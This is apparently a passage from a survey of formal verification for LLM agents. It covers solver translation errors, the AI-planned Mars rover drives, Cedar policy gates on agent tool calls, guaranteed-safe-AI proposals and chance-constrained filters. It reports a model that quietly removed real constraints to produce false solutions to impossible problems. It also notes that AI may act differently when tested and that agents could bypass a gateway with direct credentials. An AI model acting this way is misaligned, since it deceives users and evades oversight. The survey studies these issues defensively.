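Error rates depend heavily on how much the model has to write. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on translating only the goal, using informal instructions from video-game testers. All six were correct more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. Many of the errors came from ambiguous wording. If errors are independent, an agent with 96% accuracy would translate all of ten such goals correctly only about two times in three.

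Translating a whole problem into an optimization program is harder. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites an evaluation in which 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs ran and returned a solution, but only 0.5% stated the problem correctly. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. Running without an error is therefore very weak evidence that a program states the problem correctly. The survey lists missing or incorrect constraints as the most common mistake, especially constraints that a person would take for granted.

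Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, looked more closely at what goes wrong. They asked three models to write reusable programs for 100 scheduling, packing and routing problems, and ran the programs on 4,577 cases. When GPT-5.3-Codex used OR-Tools, a widely used optimization library, 10.7% of the answers it returned were wrong. They then examined 750 wrong answers from the 12 problems that contributed most to the commonest type of error. Every case was a mistranslation:

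| Cause | Share of the wrong answers examined |
|---|---|
| The model dropped a constraint from a long description | 38% |
| The program and the checker interpreted the output format differently | 36% |
| The model recognized a famous problem and wrote that one instead | 16% |
| The model misread a special value, such as a zero that means "no connection" | 10% |

The first cause is the same mistake as the forgotten cooling time. The second may be partly due to the benchmark, since Wang and colleagues describe the format as ambiguous. The third is harder to prevent with a longer prompt, because the model is in effect ignoring the text it is given. In one case, it treated a problem about where a traveller should buy goods as one about planning a tour that must visit every city.

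### Catching a mistranslation

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that comparing a formal problem with a message is circular. A program can compare the problem only with another formal version of the message, and someone would have to know that the second version is correct. Researchers have therefore looked for partial checks.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test a model as an experienced analyst would, by changing its numbers and checking how the best result responds. Each number in a message has a role, such as a capacity, a cost or a requirement, and optimization theory limits how the best result can change with it. For example, a larger budget can never make the best plan worse. In the lab example, raising the cooling time to 100 hours should make the schedule impossible. If the solver still returns a schedule that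 ends at 1, the cooling time is missing from the problem.

These tests raised no false alarms on correct problems whose roles people had labelled, while an earlier method that looked for small changes in the result flagged 54.9% of those problems. The tests found 56.1% of the main types of error that Li and Hai deliberately introduced. One audit runs the solver about 25 times, and each run takes milliseconds.

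Li and Hai also proved that such tests cannot detect some errors. The tests miss an omitted constraint if it would not affect the result in any of the tested variations. They can also miss a unit error, such as using minutes for one quantity when the message means hours, unless the message contains an interchangeable item to compare it with. The guarantee is weaker in practice because a language model also has to extract the numbers and their roles. When Li and Hai reviewed flagged problems that had still produced the right value, only 23.2% of the flags identified real defects in the problem's structure. Much of the rest was noise from the extraction, and a further consistency check removed most of that noise.

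Another check, used in *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compares the model's mathematical description of the problem with the program it wrote for the solver. An SMT solver searches for a plan that one allows and the other forbids. If the description includes the cooling hour but the program omits it, the solver returns a counterexample, such as Chloe at noon, and the system uses one version to repair the other. On 3,034 problems, this raised the share of matching pairs from 43.2% to 88.2%, but the share that both matched and gave the right answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%. More than half of the matching pairs were therefore wrong after the repair, because both versions can contain the same mistake.

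*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a rule into formal language, back into English and into formal language again, then uses an SMT solver to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. However, the test can miss omissions. If the first translation drops the cooling hour, the English version and the second translation lack it too, so the two formal versions still match.

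Testing the result in use can catch other errors. *OptiLoop* (2026) studies several generated agents that each solve their own optimization problem and must coordinate. Without checks, the result matched the correct objective value in 45% of runs. Checking each agent separately raised this to 66%, adding tests of how the agents behaved together raised it to 80%, and the full system reached 93%.

The easiest check is probably to show the user the constraints in plain words before the solver runs. A manager who reads five short lines about the lab may well notice that cooling is missing, but reading 60 constraints for a trip would be tedious for anyone.

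### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes that a language model had proposed. NASA calls them the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence. Signals take too long for anyone to steer a rover from Earth in real time, so for 28 years human planners have studied images of the ground and sent rovers a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. A mistake can end a mission, and in 2009 the Spirit rover became permanently stuck after driving into a sand trap.

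For these two drives, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave the job to Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Claude identified bedrock, boulders and sand ripples in images from orbit and used data on terrain slope. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it built the route from ten-metre segments, criticized its own draft and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

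The engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, but no solver proved anything about the route. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow passage more clearly than the orbital images did. Between waypoints, the rover's own navigation software steered it around obstacles.

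This resembles the LLM-Modulo design, in which a language model proposes plans and others object. Kambhampati and colleagues had cited NASA's mission planning as a template for it, because each specialist there can only declare "no objection" to a plan. A simulation is a weaker check than a proof, since it shows only what happens on one route if the ground is as the simulation assumes. A route through soft sand that no image reveals would pass. Two successful drives are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, so the case for safety rests on the reviewers, the simulation and the navigation software.

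A solver could have found the shortest safe path across a map with the hazards already marked. Marking the hazards was the hard part, because nobody has equations for identifying them in images. The engineers expect Claude to halve the time they spend planning routes.

### Where the weakest part lies

Wang and colleagues want models to write down the variables, constraints and objective and leave the search to verified software, as Liu and colleagues and Hao and colleagues had done. Kambhampati and colleagues agree that a model's own plans can't be trusted, but would rather have critics check those plans than have the model translate the problem for a solver. By contrast, *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) argues that models can plan without outside help if the prompt shows them how to search, and Corrêa and colleagues consider the question of whether models can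 plan nearly settled. If they are right, the translation is now the weakest part of a system with a solver, as *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) concludes.

Wang and colleagues' experiment supports using solvers. Each model wrote programs in three ways: in Python with its own search method, in Python with calls to OR-Tools, and in MiniZinc, a constraint language that passes the problem to the same solver.

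| | Own search method | OR-Tools from Python | MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex: cases solved correctly | 63.4% | 70.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: returned answers that were wrong | 18.8% | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: cases solved correctly | 60.6% | 71.6% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: returned answers that were wrong | 14.4% | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: cases solved correctly | 29.1% | 43.9% | 30.0% |
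| DeepSeek-V3.2: returned answers that were wrong | 39.1% | 16.1% | 11.2% |

Calling the solver from Python helped every model. The drop with MiniZinc supports the opposing view, since the solver was the same and only the language of the translation changed. Asking the models to speed up the search helped little, and with OR-Tools it lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's share of correct answers by more than seven percentage points, partly because the model added limits on the answer without proving them.

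In Sarkar's experiment, by contrast, reasoning in words worked better than using a solver. An open model, Gemma 4, attempted 77 small problems, such as seating plans and timetables, either by reasoning in words or by writing a program for a solver. Reasoning succeeded on 76 of them. The solver route succeeded on 65, or 69 when the system returned unsatisfiable cores to the model for repair. The solver route's failures were all in one of the seven problem types, staff scheduling, where the model had to count how many people covered each shift.

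The two results are compatible. Most of Sarkar's problems were small enough to reason through, whereas many of Wang and colleagues' cases used up the 256-second time limit. Their comparison also didn't include a model that reasons directly to each answer. A solver therefore seems to help most when the search is large and the constraints are easy to state. When a problem is small and its constraints are hard to state, translating it for the solver can introduce more errors than the solver removes.

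Sarkar concludes that the solver's real value is its proofs, since it never invents a solution to an impossible problem. The system around the solver can still produce one. Sarkar tested another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 14 impossible problems. When the system reported only that no solution existed, the model weakened or removed genuine constraints until the solver found one, and it gave a false solution in 11 cases. When the system also listed the conflicting constraints, the model gave one false solution. Without a solver, the same model gave none. A system that needs the guarantee has to prevent the model from editing the constraints after the solver reports a conflict, or at least ask the user first.

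Stronger models may also blur the division of labour between model and solver. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) found that three reasoning models, asked only to translate a problem, often solved it in their reasoning anyway. Doing so was not associated with accuracy, so the extra work was wasted. The solver is still worth running for a user who needs proof that no cheaper rota exists, because a model's own answer doesn't include that proof.

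Some requests can't be translated exactly into constraints. *TripScore* (2025) observes that solvers handle rigid rules well but vague wishes badly. If someone asks for a relaxed weekend, the model has to turn that into a rule, such as at most two museums a day. The solver then enforces the rule, and may reject a day with three small museums on the same street even if the traveller would have enjoyed it.

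## Checking an agent's actions against formal rules

Some limits on an agent are easier to write down exactly than a user's vague preferences. For example, a shop may let its support agent refund customers only up to a certain amount. The shop could ask a language model whether each refund is within the rules, but a clever message from a customer might lead the model to make an exception. A small program can compare the amount with the limit without reading the message. Developers can prove that such a program applies the written rules correctly, although an action that obeys the rules may still do harm.

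### How Cedar decides a request

Cedar is an open-source language for writing such rules, created at Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a request by its principal (who is acting), action, resource (what the action affects) and context (other facts, such as the time). Each rule permits or forbids the requests that meet its conditions.

Suppose the shop's agent acts for whichever employee is logged in, and the shop writes three rules:

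1. Permit John to issue refunds below $500.
2. Permit managers to use every tool.
3. Forbid any refund above $5,000.

| Request | Rules that match | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| John refunds $120 | 1 | Allow |
| John refunds $700 | None | Deny |
| A manager refunds $2,000 | 2 | Allow |
| A manager refunds $8,000 | 2 and 3 | Deny |

Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. A reviewer who wants to know whether anyone can refund $8,000 therefore only has to read rule 3. If permit rules could override forbid rules, the reviewer would have to read every permit rule, and reread them whenever a colleague added one. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and evaluating a rule never changes any data, so the same request with the same data always gets the same answer.

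### What the proofs cover

Cutler and colleagues modelled Cedar's authorizer, the program that makes these decisions, in the proof assistant Lean. They proved that it denies every request that matches a forbid rule or matches no permit rule. A large organisation may have thousands of rules, so the authorizer first selects those whose stated principal and resource could fit the request. Cutler and colleagues also proved that no rule it skips could have matched.

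The authorizer counts only rules that evaluate to true, so a rule that causes an error has no effect. If someone misspells "amount" in rule 3, the rule causes an error on every refund, and the authorizer allows the manager's $8,000 refund. The theorems still hold, because rule 3 never evaluated to true. To prevent this, Cedar has a validator that checks the rules against a schema, which lists the data that each kind of request contains. The validator rejects the misspelling. Cutler and colleagues proved that a rule that passes the validator can't cause such an error, provided that the data match the schema and the items that the rule mentions exist. They found several bugs while working on the proofs.

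These theorems are about the Lean model, but companies run a separate version written in the programming language Rust. To check that the two agree, Cedar's developers use differential random testing, in which a program generates random inputs, runs both versions and reports any difference. This covers only a sample of inputs, so it could miss a rare difference. Lean takes about three minutes to check all the proofs and compile the models, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), so the developers can repeat the check whenever they change the model.

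### Comparing two policies

A correct authorizer will also enforce a badly written rule. *Understanding Cedar policies*, in AWS's documentation, gives an example in which only John may issue refunds, and only for "$500 or less". The accompanying Cedar rule requires the amount to be less than 500, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500.

The validator would accept either version, since both compare a number with a number. But an SMT solver can find the difference. Cedar's analysis tool turns two sets of rules into a formula that has a solution only if one set allows a request that the other denies. If amounts are whole dollars, "less than 500" and "at most 500" differ only at 500, so the tool would return John's $500 refund as a counterexample. If the formula has no solution, the two sets allow exactly the same requests.

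Cedar leaves out general loops and other features that could make this question undecidable. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, the tool took an average of 75.1 milliseconds to write and solve a formula. In one of their examples, the rules of a to-do list application forbid interns to create lists. A developer rewrites the rules more compactly, and the solver finds that the new version also stops interns from seeing the lists they own.

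As with planning problems, the solver can only compare the formal rules with another formal version, so a person still has to decide whether $500 is within the limit.

### A gate between an agent and its tools

In March 2026, AWS made Cedar generally available as a gate for agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The rules sit outside the agent's code, and a gateway passes on each tool call only if the rules allow it. According to AWS, the gateway blocks everything by default once a company attaches a set of rules. The rule in the refund example reads the amount from the tool call's input, not from the agent's description. The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that also had a password for the payment system could avoid the check.

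Companies can write their rules in English, and the service translates them into Cedar. According to AWS, it then checks the result against the tool's schema and uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are invalid, too permissive or too restrictive. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes another system in which a verifier guides AI agents as they write Cedar policies. Such checks can expose a rule that permits far too much, but they can miss a limit that is wrong by one dollar because it looks reasonable. Small error rates also add up over a long set of rules, as they do for the planning goals that Balyo and colleagues tested.

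A formal rule can also make a decision depend on a model's output. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a rule that calls AWS's content filter and compares the score it returns, from 0 to 1, with a threshold. The authorizer will apply the threshold correctly every time, but there is no proof that a dangerous request will get a high score.

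### When every step is permitted

If John's agent issues 40 refunds of $499, it pays out $19,960, and rule 1 permits each one. Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. The shop can fix this by having its own software keep a daily total and include it in the context of each request. A fourth rule can then forbid any refund that would take the total above $10,000.

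But suppose the agent may also email customers. After a delivery failure, it writes to 10,000 of them and offers each $400 for the delay. The email rule permits this because every address belongs to a customer. The agent then pays claims as they arrive, each within the $500 limit. After 25 payments the total reaches $10,000 and the gateway blocks the rest, so nearly $4 million that the agent promised customers remains unpaid.

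The email was the harmful step, but the sender, the tool and the addresses were all acceptable. To detect the harm in advance, a checker would have to work out what customers could do after reading the message, which requires a model of the world beyond the request.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept this requirement. Their position paper, whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes AI systems with three additional parts:

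- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **Safety specification.** A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier.** A program that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

The AI itself can remain a black box if the verifier can establish that its output is safe.

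For the email, the world model could allow for any number of the recipients claiming, and the specification could limit what the shop owes to $10,000. An offer of $400 to 20 customers then passes, because they can claim at most $8,000, and an offer to 30 fails, because they could claim $12,000. This check doesn't require predicting how many customers will respond. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way in general, by listing everything they might do and proving that the system is safe in every case.

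This approach makes the verifier cautious, since it rejects the offer to 30 customers even if only five would ever claim it. The formal model may also leave something out. If a recipient posts the offer online and the agent pays strangers who claim it, the shop could owe more than the proof allowed. A language model would probably also be needed to read the email and recognise that it promises $400.

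Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building the world model, the specification and the verifier. World models range from none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers have eleven levels, from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read, and only the top three give strong guarantees by the paper's standard.

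The paper argues that tests alone can't provide such guarantees, because conditions in use may differ from test conditions and an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test. It draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better structural theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, so an agent that does long tasks needs a very accurate model.

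### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple set out to build such a system at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million for the programme, which has run since mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing power grids, under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

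ARIA has since abandoned much of this plan. In November 2025, it stopped selecting a recipient for an £18 million award to develop specialised machine learning because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary frontier models were likely to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA later cancelled the second round of funding for applications in physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat, but concluded that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

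Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. Ammann writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, and its first application is cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. Such proofs have taken much more work as systems grew, and Ammann's programme is betting that AI can do most of it.

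Under ARIA's current call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team tries to break it. Earlier projects laid groundwork. ARIA says the theory teams aim to produce a dissertation-length definition of modelling languages. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

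The new direction makes the world model easier to write. For a verified firewall, Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025, the model mainly has to describe the program, the hardware and what an attacker can do. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy systems and medical devices later, where the model would also have to cover power demand or patients.

### Missing models and undefined harm

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can build the world models needed for the most serious threats. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used a formal tool to show that certain internal bugs would not make its software fail, but the tool did not cover the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

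Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over several years to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The model would also need data about the body it simulates. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes.

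Some harms are also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a specification against misinformation would have to cover who sees the picture and what they conclude from it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The talk argues that even after proving something relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into studying the threats directly.

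One reader of Dickson's essay replied that it attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. For example, they suggest a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving this would not require simulating bodies. This seems feasible, but it works much like a forbid rule in Cedar. The machine could check each order against a list, but a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass. Dickson also points to another passage in the paper, where Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk of harmful use for any sequence.

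Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replied in the discussion that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design verifiable ones. Omohundro's main aim is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, which is close to ARIA's new direction. Another participant agreed that developers may be able to prove their own software secure, but saw no way to prove that a program will never harm other people's software. A series of ordinary database requests might trigger an unknown bug in a server elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would have to include the code of every system the program might contact. As with the refunds, each step is harmless by itself, and the difficulty remains even though no people or cells are involved.

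Other researchers hope AI will supply the missing models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model while building a symbolic version that verification tools can analyse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes verifiable world models among its priorities but acknowledges they are still hard to build.

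Another proposal is to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes software that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program to do the addition. The researchers then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The Singapore document suggests that the method may not extend to every skill, since a physicist can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. Hatfield-Dodds likewise expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning on the tasks that suit machine learning best, which leaves those tasks in need of some other kind of safety work.

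Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage if people can test the assumptions, as engineers can for a model of a car's brakes. It is much less useful for a model of how the public will react to a message, because those assumptions are harder to test.

### Limiting the probability of harm

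A system can also estimate an action's risk from past examples, without modelling how the harm would occur. *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with chance constraints, which limit the probability of breaking a rule. An AI model proposes actions, and a second network, the safety classifier, labels each one safe or unsafe. An optimization program then picks the best action whose estimated probability of being unsafe is below a limit set by the user. If no action qualifies, the program takes a default action that is assumed to be safe.

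Suppose the shop wants at most 0.1% of its automatic refunds to be fraudulent. In past cases with known outcomes, the classifier labelled 95% of honest claims as honest, but also 1% of fraudulent ones. If 2% of all claims are fraudulent, Bayes' rule gives the share of fraud among claims labelled honest:

(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.02%.

This is within the limit. But the same examples also train the classifier, so these figures may be too favourable. The framework therefore treats examples near the classifier's dividing line as if they could have fallen on the wrong side. If this adjustment raises the 1% to 3% and lowers the 95% to 90%, the upper bound becomes 0.07%, and the shop can still pay.

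The user has to supply the 2% fraud rate. If 20% of claims are actually fraudulent, the bound should be about 0.8%, eight times the limit, and the program would approve refunds that it should refuse. The guarantee also requires examples that represent future cases well, a classifier that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and a definition of "unsafe" that someone can write as a constraint.

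In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. Kim and colleagues collected 5 million safe and 5 million unsafe examples for each of two learned policies. One policy came from PPO-Lag, a standard method of training with safety limits. With the framework added to this policy, the robot entered a hazard three times in 10 million actions. Robots trained with PPO-Lag alone did so 1,000 to 3,000 times while earning a similar reward. This is a large improvement, but it was measured in a simulator that could supply millions of labelled failures. The robot's default action was to slow down and stop, which a landing rocket cannot do.

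A second test used OPT-1.3B, a small language model, which wrote 16 possible replies to each prompt. The framework chose one, or declined to answer if none qualified. The rate of harmful replies stayed below the chosen limits, and running the framework took 18% more computation. However, another neural network had labeled which example replies were harmful, so the limits apply to harm as classified by that network, which may differ from a person's judgment. One of two versions of a simpler system, which rejected replies using an ordinary classifier, performed about as well. In a third test, on production planning, the framework earned more revenue than the methods it was compared with.

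Kim and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of examples needed to keep both kinds of classification error below α. The bound grows as α⁻²ⁿ, where n is the number of measurements in the input. Halving α therefore multiplies the bound by four for one measurement and by about a million for ten. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the bound is so large for images or long texts that it is of little use.

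A shop probably has years of records showing which refunds were fraudulent, and it can pass doubtful claims to an employee. But it probably has few examples of emails that promised millions of dollars by mistake.
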